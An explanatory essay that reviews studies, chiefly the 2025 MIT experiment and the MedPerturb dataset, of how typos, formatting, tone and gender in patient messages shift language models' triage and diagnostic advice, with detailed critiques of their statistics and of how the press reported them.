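# How non-clinical features of patient messages change medical advice from language models

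## What counts as a non-clinical feature, and how its effect is measured

People bring health questions to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some hospitals also use them to draft replies to patients or sort incoming messages by urgency. Researchers have begun to test whether the models' advice depends only on the medical facts in a message or also on how the patient wrote it.

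Suppose a patient writes, "My left calf has been swollen and sore since Tuesday, two days after a long flight. Should I see a doctor?" Another patient with the same symptoms after the same flight writes, "hi!! so my left calf has been swolen and sore since tuesday, two days after a long flight. shoud i see a doctor??" A swollen calf after a flight can mean a blood clot, which is dangerous if it travels to the lungs. A consistent adviser would tell both patients to see a clinician promptly, and the clinician would probably order an ultrasound scan. The exclamation marks and typos in the second message are no reason to advise that patient to stay home.

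A *non-clinical feature* is any property of a message that is irrelevant to the patient's diagnosis and appropriate care, such as spelling, spacing or capitalization. Tone and gender fit the definition less clearly. A *perturbation* is a deliberate change to a text that is meant to leave its clinical facts unchanged. The *baseline* is the original text, or the result a model or doctor gets on it. A *gold label* is the answer researchers treat as correct, usually because clinicians gave it.

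### Where the line is disputed

A perturbation is defined by the intention to keep a message's meaning the same, but a rewrite can change the meaning by accident. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) gives a sample pair of sentences that are supposed to mean the same thing. The original is "The physician recommends starting insulin therapy immediately," and the reworded version is "Immediately, the physician recommends initiating insulin therapy." In the second sentence, "immediately" describes the recommending instead of the starting of insulin, so a careful reader could conclude that the treatment is less urgent. If a model changed its advice between those two sentences, I would hesitate to call that a mistake.

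Tone raises the same worry on a larger scale, since a patient who "thinks" there is "maybe" a rash may simply have a faint rash, and a doctor could reasonably treat the hedge as information. Sex is clinical for some conditions and irrelevant for others. *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025), an MIT experiment on typing, tone and gender, therefore excluded cases such as ovarian, cervical and prostate cancer before swapping patients' gender. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up collection of 800 texts, also excluded cases that mention sex-specific organs, menstruation or pregnancy. These filters catch the obvious cases but leave in many conditions where sex affects how likely a diagnosis is without settling it. A suspected clot in the calf is one example. Pregnancy and some contraceptive pills raise the risk of a clot,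 so a doctor who learns that the patient is a woman of 30 has one more question to ask.

*Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) relies on physicians to decide which rewrites are non-clinical. It kept only the cases in which most physicians gave the same recommendation for the original and the rewritten text, then measured whether the models' recommendations changed on those cases. This removes rewrites that changed the case in doctors' judgment. It also selects cases on which doctors are consistent, so the physicians' own stability on that subset (their performance changes by 0.8 percentage points on average) is nearly guaranteed and shouldn't count as a finding about doctors.

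### The test, step by step

The test starts with a set of cases, often from one of three sources. OncQA contains 100 cancer cases written by GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, each with a short medical record and a message from the imagined patient. r/AskaDocs contains real posts from a Reddit forum where verified clinicians answer questions from the public. In one post, a 21-year-old woman describes her first seizure, her boyfriend's attempt to resuscitate her, a nurse practitioner who insisted that she had only fainted, and parents who think she exaggerates. Clinical and non-clinical details are hard to separate in a case like this, because the boyfriend's account of her stiffening and turning blue is the best evidence that it was a seizure. MedQA contains questions in the style of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), which American doctors must pass.

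After removing the cases where sex matters, Gourabathina and colleagues had 61 of the 100 OncQA cases, 147 of 175 Reddit posts, and 1,333 of 2,000 cases in a set that combined MedQA with dermatology cases. (The first two come to 208, although the same paper elsewhere counts 225 patient vignettes, the usual word for short written descriptions of a patient. The paper does not reconcile the two figures.)

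The messages are then rewritten to add these features. A few lines of code can put a text in capitals or add typos. To change gender and tone, the MIT researchers used another language model, Llama-3-8B, a small open model that Meta released in 2024, with instructions such as to swap the gender and change nothing else. They checked the rewrites by hand, and they list the use of machine-written changes as a limitation. A model told to sound anxious may not write the way anxious patients do.

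The researchers then give the model both versions several times each, because a language model picks each piece of text partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The MIT group asked three times at a temperature of 0.7, a moderate value.

Researchers must then turn each reply into a decision they can count. Several studies use the same three yes/no *triage questions*: whether the patient should look after the problem at home (MANAGE), whether they should come to a clinic, urgent care or an emergency department (VISIT), and whether they need a test, scan, specialist referral or other medical resource (RESOURCE). For the calf, the answers are no, yes and yes. A "yes" to MANAGE means less care, while a "yes" to either of the others means more. Researchers call it *reduced care* when a perturbation moves an answer toward less care.

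There are two ways to get those answers. In *The Medium is the Message*, the models replied in ordinary prose, and Llama-3-8B extracted the three decisions from each reply. For MedPerturb, Gourabathina and colleagues asked the models the yes/no questions directly and used Llama-3-8B to extract the "yes" or "no" from each answer. Prose replies are closer to what a patient would see, but a long reply is easier for the extracting model to misread, and a misreading could be mistaken for a change in advice. For *The Medium is the Message*, the team verified the extracted decisions by hand. Both methods lose some nuance. For example, "Rest it tonight and go in tomorrow if it is no better" is sensible advice for many complaints but doesn't fit a yes or no answer.

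Last comes the comparison: in what share of cases does the decision for the rewritten message differ from the decision for the original?

### Why sampling noise has to come off

That share is misleading on its own because it includes *sampling noise*, the variation in a model's answers when it gets exactly the same input again. If a model answers the VISIT question for 100 messages, once in the original wording and once with typos, 14 answers might differ. If 9 answers also differ when the model gets the original messages a second time, only the remaining 5 percentage points might be an effect of typos. Gourabathina and colleagues correct for this by reporting each rate relative to the rate at which the baseline answers differ from a re-sampled set of baseline answers.

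The subtraction has a blind spot, which a little algebra exposes. Take one patient, and let *p* be the chance that the model recommends a visit for the original message and *q* the chance for the rewritten one. Two independent answers to the original disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). An answer to the original and an answer to the rewrite disagree with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). The difference, which is what remains after the subtraction, simplifies to

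(*q* − *p*)(1 − 2*p*).

If the model is nearly certain to begin with, so that *p* is close to 0 or 1, the corrected figure is about the size of the true shift. If *p* is 0.8 and the typos lower it to 0.6, the true shift is 20 percentage points but the corrected figure is 12. If the rewrite instead raises *p* to 1, the corrected figure is minus 12, as though the perturbation had made the advice steadier, which in a sense it has. When *p* is 0.5, the corrected figure is zero whatever the rewrite does. A small corrected figure can therefore hide real movement in cases where the model was uncertain.

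One remedy is to compare whole sets of answers. *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (2024) uses a statistical hypothesis test to compare the distributions of a model's outputs before and after the change. *Compared to What?* (2026) applies one such test, a permutation test, to MedPerturb. If a perturbation had no effect, the labels "original" and "rewritten" would be interchangeable, so the test shuffles them many times and counts how often the resulting gap is at least as large as the real one. Hedged and colourful rewrites had effects larger than sampling noise on every task for both models in that analysis.

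*Compared to What?* also applies a stricter test. Even a harmless rewording tends to change a model's answers somewhat, so the researchers compare each perturbation with a plain paraphrase that alters the text about as much. Some effects that pass the noise test fail this one. The paraphrase is the right comparison for finding out whether a model reacts to a particular feature, such as gender. It matters less for a patient like the one with the swollen calf, because advice that changes with any rewording is still unstable.

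### Consistency and accuracy

Consistency measures whether a model's advice stays the same when a non-clinical feature changes, while accuracy measures whether the advice is right. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 cases correctly at baseline, and after a perturbation 10 of its right answers turn wrong and 10 of its wrong answers turn right. Its accuracy is still 80%, but 20 people have received different advice because of their typing. Conversely, a model that told everyone to stay at home would be perfectly consistent but wrong for every patient who needed care.

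The direction of the errors also matters. If the 10 new errors are sick people told to stay home and the 10 corrections are healthy people spared a clinic visit, harm has increased even though the score is unchanged. Gourabathina told MIT News (*LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*, 2025) that failing to recommend a visit a patient needs does much more harm than recommending an unnecessary one. Her group therefore reports reduced care separately from overall accuracy.

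Consistency is also easier to measure, since it needs no gold label. The MIT team had gold labels for 80% of OncQA and 60% of the Reddit posts. If those shares hold for the filtered sets, their claims about erroneous advice on patient messages rest on roughly 137 cases, compared with 208 for their claims about changed advice.

### Patient messages and exam questions

A MedQA question gives the patient's age, history, findings and test results in tidy prose and asks the model to choose one answer from a short list. *Beyond MedQA* (2025), a survey of clinical decision-making tasks, contrasts this with a first appointment, where the doctor may have neither history nor results and must work out what to ask. A chatbot answering a patient's message is in a similar position to that doctor, except that the patient chooses which facts to mention.

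The difference affects which perturbations are possible. The MIT researchers left the hedged and colourful rewrites out of the exam-based cases because a clinician had written the text, so there was no patient's voice to alter. Researchers can, however, reorder or replace an exam question's answer options, which patient messages lack. Exam questions are also easier to mark because they have an answer key, whereas the gold label for a Reddit post is a clinician's judgement, and another clinician may disagree.

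In a systematic review of medical benchmarks, Chang Seok Bang, of Hallym University in South Korea, and co-authors write that models now routinely beat humans on licensing exams, but that how this carries over to clinical practice remains poorly characterized. Gourabathina and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4, a 2023 model, scored 71% on MedQA but only 28% on cases from real health records. The records differ from exam questions in much more than style, so the drop is evidence that the two kinds of test measure different things, but it doesn't show how sensitive the model is to wording. Some researchers now use both kinds of test. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* starts with MedQA and then moves to HealthBench, a set of open-ended cases that 262 physicians helped write.

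### How realistic the tests are

Chang, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) asked how many of these tests resemble situations that occur in a clinic. Their review, *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, appeared in the *Journal of Medical Systems*. They defined robustness as a model's ability to keep performing when inputs or context change. They searched medical and computing databases and preprint servers for work from January 2023 to 23 September 2025, found 9,440 records, and included 33 studies that tested robustness. Six dated from 2024 and 27 from 2025, and 20 were preprints at the time of the search.

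Eleven of the 33 studies (33%) used clinically plausible scenarios throughout, three mixed plausible and implausible tests, and 19 were implausible. Fifteen of those 19 were implausible because of what the reviewers call intentional misrepresentation, such as telling a model to justify an answer known to be wrong or hiding instructions inside a medical image. Three used inputs that no clinic would produce, such as text with a symptom replaced by a masking token. Expert involvement did not guarantee realism, since eight of the 19 studies that reported it had plausible designs.

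MedPerturb is the remaining study coded as implausible, because it swaps patients' gender. I think this coding misses the purpose of the swap, which is only to make the comparison fair. No patient changes from a woman to a man between two messages, but each message is ordinary by itself. The reviewers also define plausibility by what a practising clinician might ask, which is a poor fit for messages that patients write. And they class Safrai's 2024 test of small talk added to exam questions as intentional misrepresentation, alongside the hidden instructions, though patients do make small talk. So I would read the 33% as a fair sign that the field leans toward attacks on models, but a poor guide to the studies of typing, tone and gender; *The Medium is the Message* is not among the 33.

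Chang and colleagues call their three-way coding preliminary and acknowledge that it was partly subjective. They did not grade the quality of the studies or pool the results. They also criticize nearly every study for giving the model a single isolated prompt, whereas doctors revise a diagnosis as new information comes in. This criticism holds up better than their other one, and it also applies to most of the experiments on patient messages.

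## The 2025 MIT experiment on typos, spacing, tone and gender in patient messages

The MIT experiment on patient messages began as a study of gender alone. Abinitha Gourabathina, a graduate student, was swapping gender cues in patient notes when she noticed that formatting errors such as extra spaces also changed the models' answers, according to MIT News. She and her colleagues Walter Gerych, Eileen Pan and Marzyeh Ghassemi then widened the study to the way a message looks and sounds. They presented their paper, *The Medium is the Message*, in Athens in June 2025 at the Association for Computing Machinery's conference on fairness, accountability and transparency (FAccT). The press covered it widely, sometimes claiming more than the data support.

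### Nine ways to change a message

The researchers changed each message in nine ways, meant to mimic particular groups of patients or formatting errors.

| Change | What was done to the text | Whom or what it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Gender swapped | Llama-3-8B swapped the gender | Female patients |
| Gender removed | Llama-3-8B took out gender markers | Non-binary patients and others who use gender-neutral pronouns |
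| Uncertain | Llama-3-8B added hedges such as "sort of," "maybe" and "suppose" | Patients with health anxiety |
| Colorful | Llama-3-8B added words such as "wow," "good heavens" and "really" | Patients with a dramatic disposition |
| Exclamation | Code turned full stops into exclamation marks | Patients with limited English or little experience of technology; formatting errors |
| Typos | Code inserted or replaced letters at 3% of positions | The same |
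| Extra spaces | Code inserted one to three spaces or line breaks at 1.5% of positions | The same |
| Lowercase | Code put everything in small letters | The same |
| Uppercase | Code put everything in capitals | The same |

One of the OncQA cases is a 51-year-old woman on immunotherapy for melanoma, who asks whether a new rash is a side effect of her treatment. The uncertain version begins "I think I've developed a rash" and ends with "I'm not sure." The colorful version opens with "Oh god" and asks whether the rash is "really" a side effect, which sounds more doubtful than the original question. In the typo version she has had the rash for the "pastV feWw days" and worries about "somekthing else." That makes four errors in 30 words. People who mistype usually hit a neighboring key, drop a letter or spell by ear, and rarely put a capital W in the middle of "few." The typo results therefore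 apply to heavily garbled text and are weak evidence of what one ordinary slip would do.

The gender swap also altered people other than the patient. In the Reddit post about a first seizure, Llama-3-8B changed the 21-year-old woman to a man, her boyfriend to a girlfriend, and the female nurse practitioner who disbelieved her to a male one. If a model's advice differs for the new version, any of the three changes could be the cause.

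Gourabathina and colleagues compared the length and sentiment of the messages before and after each change, to show that the changes were small and to identify possible confounders. The colorful rewrite added the most text, raising average length from 115 to 132 on OncQA and from 175 to 193 on Reddit (the paper gives no unit, but words would fit). The sentiment scores are less useful because capitalization evidently affects the scoring tool. Lowercase OncQA messages scored −0.941 against −0.741 for the originals, although the words were the same.

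In the web version of the paper, the sample case with gender removed still has "Gender: male" in its record, and the sample with extra spaces has the word "male" in the middle of sentences. Both places should be blank, so the most likely explanation is a typesetting fault. Anyone reusing the data should check the messages themselves, because a stray "male" there would spoil the results for both changes.

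### The models and what they had to do

The four models date from 2023 and 2024. GPT-4 was the large commercial model. Llama-3-70B and Llama-3-8B are open models from Meta with about 70 billion and 8 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Palmyra-Med, from the company Writer, is a medical model with 20 billion. The main results are averages across all four models, so none of the figures below is for GPT-4 alone.

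The prompt gave the model the role of a primary care physician for the Reddit posts and an oncologist for OncQA. The model had to decide whether it had enough information to answer the patient, then recommend treatment if it did or name what else it needed from the health record if it didn't. The prompt ended with an instruction to think step by step.

This prompt allows replies that contain no decision. A reply can request the patient's latest blood count without saying whether she should stay home, but Llama-3-8B still had to extract a yes or no from it for MANAGE, VISIT and RESOURCE. The paper doesn't report how often replies requested more information, or whether garbled messages made such requests more common. If they did, some of the measured changes in advice would be requests for clarification, which are a reasonable response to such messages.

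The paper reports 6,750 replies per model, which is 225 cases in ten versions, three times each. It doesn't explain why it uses 225 cases when 208 remained after filtering, but the total is based on 225, so the number isn't a slip in one sentence. Across four models, that makes 27,000 replies with three decisions in each. The researchers give no error rate for their hand check of those decisions.

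### Three rates and a worked example

Gourabathina and colleagues measured the effect with three rates. In the definitions below, *B* is the model's answer to the original message, *P* is its answer to the changed message, and *V* is the clinicians' gold label. There are *n* cases, of which *m* have a label.

The *treatment shift rate* is the share of cases in which the answer changed in either direction:

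(number of cases with *P* ≠ *B*) / *n*

The *reduced care rate* is the share of cases in which the answer changed from more care to less:

(number of cases with *P* ≠ *B* and *B* = more care) / *n*

The *reduced care errors rate* counts only the reductions that the clinicians' label contradicts, as a share of the labelled cases:

(number of labelled cases with *P* ≠ *B*, *B* = more care and *V* = more care) / *m*

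From each rate the researchers then subtracted the same rate for a repeat run of the originals.

In an invented example, a model answers the MANAGE question for 100 patients and tells 40 of them to look after themselves at home. On a repeat run with identical messages, 8 answers change, 4 in each direction. With the colorful messages, 15 answers change, 9 from seeking care to staying home and 6 the other way.

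The shift rate is 15% minus 8%, or 7 points. The reduced care rate is 9% minus 4%, or 5 points. Suppose 70 of the 100 patients have a gold label, and 5 of those 70 were newly told to stay home when they should have been seen, compared with 2 in the repeat run. The rate of reduced care errors is then 5/70 minus 2/70, or about 4.3 points.

With the colorful wording, the number of patients advised to manage at home rises from 40 to 43, because 9 join the group and 6 leave it. So a shift rate of 7 points and a reduced care rate of 5 points can accompany a rise of only 3 points in self-management advice. If equal numbers join and leave the group in the repeat run, as they should on average, the rise equals twice the reduced care rate minus the shift rate, which here is 10 minus 7.

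### What happened to the advice

The table shows the results in percentage points above the repeat run, averaged over the models and both sets of patient messages. A dagger marks a result that was not statistically significant. The last row is the simple mean of the nine rows above it, which doesn't match the averages the researchers report.

| Change | MANAGE shift | VISIT shift | RESOURCE shift | MANAGE reduced care | VISIT reduced care | MANAGE reduced care errors | VISIT reduced care errors |
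|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender swapped | 7.82 | 1.73 | 2.69 | 5.15 | 4.07 | 5.07 | 3.29 |
| Gender removed | 7.38 | 2.66 | 2.65 | 3.07 | 3.15 | 3.28 | 2.57 |
| Uncertain | 9.78 | 1.84 | 1.49 | 3.01 | 2.36 | 2.27 | 1.95 |
| Colorful | 12.93 | 5.42 | 6.88 | 6.52 | 3.77 | 5.90 | 3.64 |
| Exclamation | 6.77 | 2.47 | 2.20 | 3.54 | 3.61 | 3.05 | 1.65 |
| Typos | 7.01 | 3.14 | 0.88 | 0.96† | 1.90 | 1.79 | 1.08† |
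| Extra spaces | 6.40 | 0.94 | 0.29† | 3.55 | 3.95 | 3.09 | 2.40 |
| Lowercase | 5.97 | 1.32 | 2.10 | 5.16 | 3.85 | 4.57 | 2.89 |
| Uppercase | 5.43 | 2.08 | 1.04 | 3.57 | 2.80 | 2.94 | 1.28 |
| Average as reported | 7.31 | 2.76 | 3.20 | 4.55 | 3.79 | 4.12 | 2.73 |
| Mean of the nine rows | 7.72 | 2.40 | 2.25 | 3.84 | 3.27 | 3.55 | 2.31 |

All nine changes shifted the MANAGE answers by more than sampling noise. Colorful language had the largest effect, at 12.93 ± 4.70 points. The VISIT and RESOURCE answers shifted much less. Reduced care on RESOURCE, which the table leaves out, rose by 0.99 points on average.

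The team tested significance with an analysis of variance and a Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter threshold when researchers run many tests. They divided the usual 5% threshold by nine, the number of changes to the messages, although three rates and three questions for each change make 81 tests. That matters little, since 71 of the 81 were significant. A bigger concern is that each patient appears twelve times, because four models each answered three times, and answers about the same patient tend to be similar. The paper doesn't mention any adjustment for this, so the true margins of error are probably wider than the published ones.

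MANAGE is also the hardest of the three decisions to classify. A reply such as "keep the rash clean and call us if it spreads" could count as self-management or not. The four models agreed with one another least on MANAGE and most on RESOURCE. When Gourabathina and colleagues later asked a similar set of models the question directly for MedPerturb, the models almost never recommended self-management. The large MANAGE figures therefore depend more than the figures for the other two decisions on how the researchers ask the question and interpret the reply. The change in VISIT is probably a better guide to what would happen to a patient next.

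### Which way the advice moved

The paper's abstract describes changes that "reduce care allocation to patients." The table shows reductions, but it also shows a good deal of movement toward more care.

By the rule from the worked example, the reported averages imply that the share of patients told to self-manage rose by about 1.8 points (twice 4.55, minus 7.31). The mean of the nine rows implies no rise, because the extra changes split evenly between less care and more. For example, colorful language, which had the biggest shift, produced 6.52 points of extra changes toward self-management and 6.41 points away from it.

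For VISIT, by contrast, the reduced care rate is higher than the shift rate for most of the nine changes. Every reduction is also a shift, so this is possible only because each rate has its own repeat run subtracted. With genders swapped, the advice switched from "come in" to "no visit" more often than in the repeat run, and switched the other way less often. By the same rule, the share of patients advised to come in fell for all nine changes, by an average of 4 to 5 points. These estimates are rough, since they combine averages that have margins of one or two points each, but they suggest that the evidence for reduced care is stronger for clinic visits than for self-management.

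Most news reports led with the self-management finding. MIT News reported a "7 to 9 percent increase in self-management suggestions" for all nine kinds of change. In the paper, that range is how often the MANAGE answer changed in either direction, and the nine individual figures run from 5.43 to 12.93. HealthDay (2025) also said models were 7% to 9% more likely to recommend self-care, and Medical Economics' *Even a small typo can throw off AI medical advice* made much the same claim.

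Press coverage overstated the effect of typos. Landymore, in *AI Does Something Subtly Bizarre If You Make Typos*, wrote that a chatbot is more likely to advise against seeking care if a message contains typos, and a later piece in Futurism blamed "a single typo." Typos changed the MANAGE answer 7.01 points more often than noise did, but they raised reduced care on that question by only 0.96 points, with a margin of error of 2.64, so nearly all the extra changes were toward more care. The press claim has some support, because typos significantly raised reduced care on VISIT (by 1.90 points) and reduced-care errors on MANAGE (by 1.79 points). But typos were among the mildest of the nine changes on every measure of reduced care, and the paper did not test the effect of just one typo.

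Gourabathina and colleagues were more careful in their discussion section, where they attribute the disparities to "overall brittleness in the model's behavior, rather than consistent or directional effects" of particular changes. They say they aimed to show that responses change, without claiming that any given increase or decrease will reliably occur. This is a fair reading of the MANAGE results, but it is in tension with the abstract. It also rules out warning patients that spelling errors will lead the AI to send them home.

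### Errors and overall accuracy

Altering the wording of the patient messages did not change overall accuracy, but errors that recommended too little care rose by 4.12 points on MANAGE. The altered wording must therefore also have corrected a similar number of wrong answers, which fits how answers on MANAGE changed in both directions.

The researchers conclude that overall accuracy is a poor indicator of whether a model reasons well. But the altered wording also corrected some advice, and the paper reports no rate for these corrections. A *corrected care rate*, calculated like the reduced care errors rate but for patients whose advice changed from too little care to enough, would have shown whether the harm outweighed the benefit.

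The error figures also cover only the cases with gold labels, and the team kept only the best-scored clinician responses as labels. Cases with a clear, well-rated answer may be easier than the rest. For the unlabelled posts, where clinicians might disagree about whether the patient should come in, nobody knows how many of the changes in advice were mistakes.

### The small model behind the rewrites

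Llama-3-8B, which wrote the gender and tone changes and extracted the decisions, was also one of the models under test.

Llama-3-8B's rewriting may have inflated the results. The four changes it wrote have the four largest MANAGE shifts in the table, from 7.38 to 12.93 points, while the five made with code range from 5.43 to 7.01. Tone and gender may affect a model more than spelling does. But a language model that retypes a message can also drop a detail, merge two sentences or soften a symptom without being told to, while code leaves the rest of the message unchanged. The team's hand checks should have caught the obvious failures. The experiment lacks a control in which Llama-3-8B rewrites the message without adding any tone, like the plain paraphrases in *Compared to What?*.

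The extraction is less worrying. If Llama-3-8B misreads replies at random, it misreads the repeat run just as often, so the subtraction removes most of the effect. The results would be biased if colorful messages drew chattier replies and Llama-3-8B misread those more often. Only the hand checks guard against this. The researchers also list the machine annotator and the partial labels as limitations, and plan to collect changes written by people.

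An appendix repeats the patient-message test at temperature 0, the setting at which a model should give the same answer every time. This should show whether random variation affects the results, but the appendix's text and table disagree. In the text, the researchers assume a baseline change of 0% and report that 24% of recommendations flipped, averaged over all changes and models. In the table, the unchanged baseline has a shift rate of 24.00% on all three questions, and the changed messages range from 24.00% to 32.50%.

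If the text is right, the effect at temperature 0 is far larger than in the main experiment. If the table is right, the excess on MANAGE averages about 2.4 points, and typos add only 0.8. The ranking of the changes also differs from the main experiment, with gender swapping having the largest effect at temperature 0. Colorful language adds just 1.5 points on MANAGE, compared with 12.93 in the main table. This test isn't evidence for or against the main results until someone reruns it from the released code.

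### Women, men and guessed gender

The researchers compared female and male patients on the same three rates. On VISIT, under most of the message changes, women's advice changed more often than men's and switched more often from a visit to no visit, and more of those switches were errors according to the clinicians' labels. On MANAGE, men's advice changed more often, even in the repeat run of the original messages. Yet a greater proportion of women ended up with advice to self-manage, and a greater proportion got that advice wrongly.

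The most widely repeated figure is a gap of about 7 points in errors between female and male patients, which the paper reports for messages with extra spaces. MIT News did not mention the extra spaces and wrote that models made about 7 percent more errors for female patients, and HealthDay did the same. Medical Economics linked the increase to white space but put it at more than 5% for women.

A seven-point gap is large if it is real, but it involves few patients. If half of the roughly 137 patients with gold labels are women, which the paper doesn't state, the gap amounts to about five patients, each counted several times across models and runs. The women and men are also different people with different complaints. If the women's posts happened to include more borderline cases, where a model alternates between "come in" and "wait and see," their advice would change more often for reasons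 unrelated to gender. Landymore wondered whether the models had learned doctors' habit of playing down women's complaints. That is possible, but comparing two different groups of patients can't show it.

Swapping the gender within the same message avoids this problem, and it changed advice by 7.82 points on MANAGE. But the main table combines messages changed from female to male with messages changed from male to female, so it doesn't show which sex got less care.

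The team then removed the gender markers, asked each model to guess whether the patient was male or female, and compared the advice for the two guessed groups. Even the most accurate model, Llama-3-8B, guessed correctly only 55% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance, and Llama-3-70B and Palmyra-Med guessed "male" too often. Still, the differences in advice between guessed women and guessed men resembled those between real women and real men. Gourabathina and colleagues infer that a model's perception of a patient's gender is key to understanding its biases.

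The paper's appendix supports another explanation. On OncQA, GPT-4 did not recommend urgent action for any patient it guessed to be female. It may guess that a patient is a woman and then treat her case as less urgent. Or a mild case may lead it both to give calm advice and, when asked, to guess that the patient is a woman. The gap between guessed women and guessed men would then be a gap between mild and serious cases. Telling the model the patient's gender and keeping everything else fixed would distinguish the two explanations.

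A side experiment outside medicine has the same difficulty. The models had to name a person's profession from a short biography, using 1,000 biographies from the Bias in Bios dataset. Their accuracy did not differ significantly by the person's actual gender, but it did differ by the gender the model guessed, in the original texts and in every altered version. With the gender markers gone, the main clue to gender is the work the person describes. If a model guesses "female" for nurses and "male" for surgeons, and identifies one of those jobs more accurately, the gap would appear even if perceived gender had no effect on its answers.

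### Diagnosis in simulated conversations

The last part of the study moved from triage to diagnosis, using 1,333 exam-style and dermatology cases with known diagnoses. A framework called CRAFT-MD turned each written case into a conversation between two AI agents, a patient and a doctor, both played by GPT-4. The patient had to answer each question in one plain sentence, using only the facts in the case. The doctor asked questions until it was confident and then named one diagnosis. GPT-4 also extracted the diagnoses from the replies for comparison with the correct answers.

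The researchers presented each case in four settings: the written vignette, a conversation with one question, a conversation with several questions, and a summary of the longer conversation. They applied seven of the nine changes, leaving out the two that alter the patient's tone, and all four models lost accuracy.

| Setting | Average change in diagnostic accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Written vignette | −7.5 |
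| Single question | −6.9 |
| Several questions | −7.6 |
| Summary of the conversation | −7.2 |

Every individual result was significant, with losses ranging from 5.2 points for exclamation marks in the written vignette to 9.1 points for extra spaces in the longer conversation. The table gives only the losses, so a 7-point loss could be a fall from 80% to 73% or from 40% to 33%.

In the table, accuracy fell by 7.5 points when the model read the written case, by 7.6 after a conversation with several questions, and by less with a single question. These figures don't support the statement by Gourabathina and colleagues that the problems they found are amplified in conversation, or MIT News's description of the inconsistencies as even more pronounced there. Overall accuracy held steady on the patient messages, but those messages tested triage and these cases tested diagnosis, on different patients,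 so the difference can't be attributed to conversation.

Uppercase text, lowercase text, typos and a swapped gender all lowered accuracy by about the same amount, which is surprising if each feature affects the model's reasoning in its own way. Sampling noise can't explain the losses, because it raises accuracy as often as it lowers it. One possible explanation is that the model was trained on many of the questions. About nine tenths of the original 2,000 cases came from MedQA, whose questions have been public since 2020, and a model trained on them might do best on the exact original text, so any change would lower its accuracy. This is a guess that the study doesn't test, though the 100 unpublished dermatology cases in the set could be used to test it.

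The paper's description also doesn't make clear whether the researchers altered the written case before the conversation began or the finished conversation. If they put typos into the case, the "patient" read the garbled version and answered in its own clean sentences, so the "doctor" may never have seen a typo. The lost accuracy would then come from facts that the "patient" misread or left out. If they altered the finished conversation, the "doctor" saw the typos directly. These two problems would need different fixes in a real chatbot.

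The accuracy gaps between women and men in this test mostly persisted when the cases were altered. Swapping or removing gender narrowed the gaps, but both changes lowered accuracy by more than 7 points in every setting. A hospital that removed gender from patient messages to treat women and men alike might therefore narrow the gap but get more wrong diagnoses.

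## Physicians and models judging the same reworded cases

In the 2025 experiment on typos, tone and gender, no clinician read the reworded messages. The gold labels came from clinicians' answers to the originals, so a model could be marked wrong for changing its advice even when a doctor reading the same rewrite would have done the same. Gourabathina and colleagues at MIT have since run two studies in which people and models judged the same reworded messages. The human raters were medical students in MedPerturb (2025) and practicing physicians in *Sense and Sensitivity* (September 2026).

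### Thirty-six medical students and four models

MedPerturb contains 800 texts made from 200 cases. One hundred are patient messages, half from OncQA and half from r/AskaDocs. Each appears in its original form, with the gender swapped, with the gender removed, in an uncertain tone and in a colorful tone. The other hundred are exam-style and dermatology vignettes. For each of these, GPT-4 simulated a conversation between doctor and patient, as in the 2025 experiment, and then condensed the patient's answers into a summary.

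Four models from 2023 and 2024 (GPT-4, Llama-3-70B, Llama-3-8B and Palmyra-Med) answered the three triage questions three times for every text. The researchers recruited 36 American medical students as human raters through Centaur Labs, a company that supplies medical annotators. Three students read each text, and nobody read two versions of the same case. The researchers call these raters clinicians, but 31% of them were in their first two years of medical school and had probably treated few patients.

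The students often disagreed with one another. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, stayed between 0.2 and 0.4 for the students and averaged about 0.12 higher for the models. Because different students read the different versions of a case, some of the apparent response to new wording is disagreement between students.

People and models differed most in how often they recommended self-management. Students recommended it about 37% more often than the models did, presumably meaning percentage points, since the models almost never recommended it. Gourabathina and colleagues conclude that models are too cautious and would strain a health system by ordering too many tests.

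The instructions may explain part of this gap. The students first worked through three sample answers, two of which were yes to self-management. In one sample, a woman with advanced melanoma developed joint pain during immunotherapy. The recommended answer was yes to all three questions: treat the pain at home for now, come in, and have further tests. A note explained that a patient can both self-manage and schedule a visit. The models got the questions without the samples or the note, and a model could reasonably take "self-manage at home" to mean "instead of seeing a doctor." Small differences of this kind do affect the answers. In a side test at temperature 0, the models' answers changed in 11% to 21% of cases when the three questions were asked together instead of one at a time.

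### Mutual information as a measure of stability

To find out who was more sensitive to gender and tone, the researchers measured *mutual information*, which is how much a rater's answer to the original text tells you about the answer to the rewritten one. If *a* is the answer to the original and *b* the answer to the rewrite, it is

MI = Σ P(*a*, *b*) · log [ P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*) · P(*b*)) ]

where the sum runs over the four combinations of yes and no. If the two answers have nothing to do with each other, P(*a*, *b*) equals P(*a*) · P(*b*), the logarithm is zero, and so is the total. Students scored significantly higher than models for nearly every question and type of rewrite, and the researchers concluded that gender and tone influence models more than people.

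This conclusion doesn't follow, because mutual information also depends on how varied the answers are. Suppose a student advises self-management for 50 of 100 patients, and a rewrite changes the advice for 20 patients, 10 in each direction. The mutual information is 0.28 bits. Now suppose a model advises self-management for only 2 of the 100 patients, and after the rewrite it advises it for one of those 2 and one other patient. Only 2 answers have changed, but the mutual information is 0.04 bits. A model that never advised self-management, before or after the rewrite, would score zero, the worst possible result, even though none of its answers changed.

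The models in MedPerturb were close to that extreme. They almost always answered no to self-management and yes to tests and referrals. The researchers chose mutual information because averages so near 0 and 1 leave little room to show a shift, but mutual information is least informative about stability when averages are that extreme. A count of changed answers would have been easier to interpret, but they used one only for the summaries and conversations, not for gender and tone. So MedPerturb's main comparison is weak evidence that models are less steady than people, although *Compared to What?* found that tone affected the models' answers beyond sampling noise.

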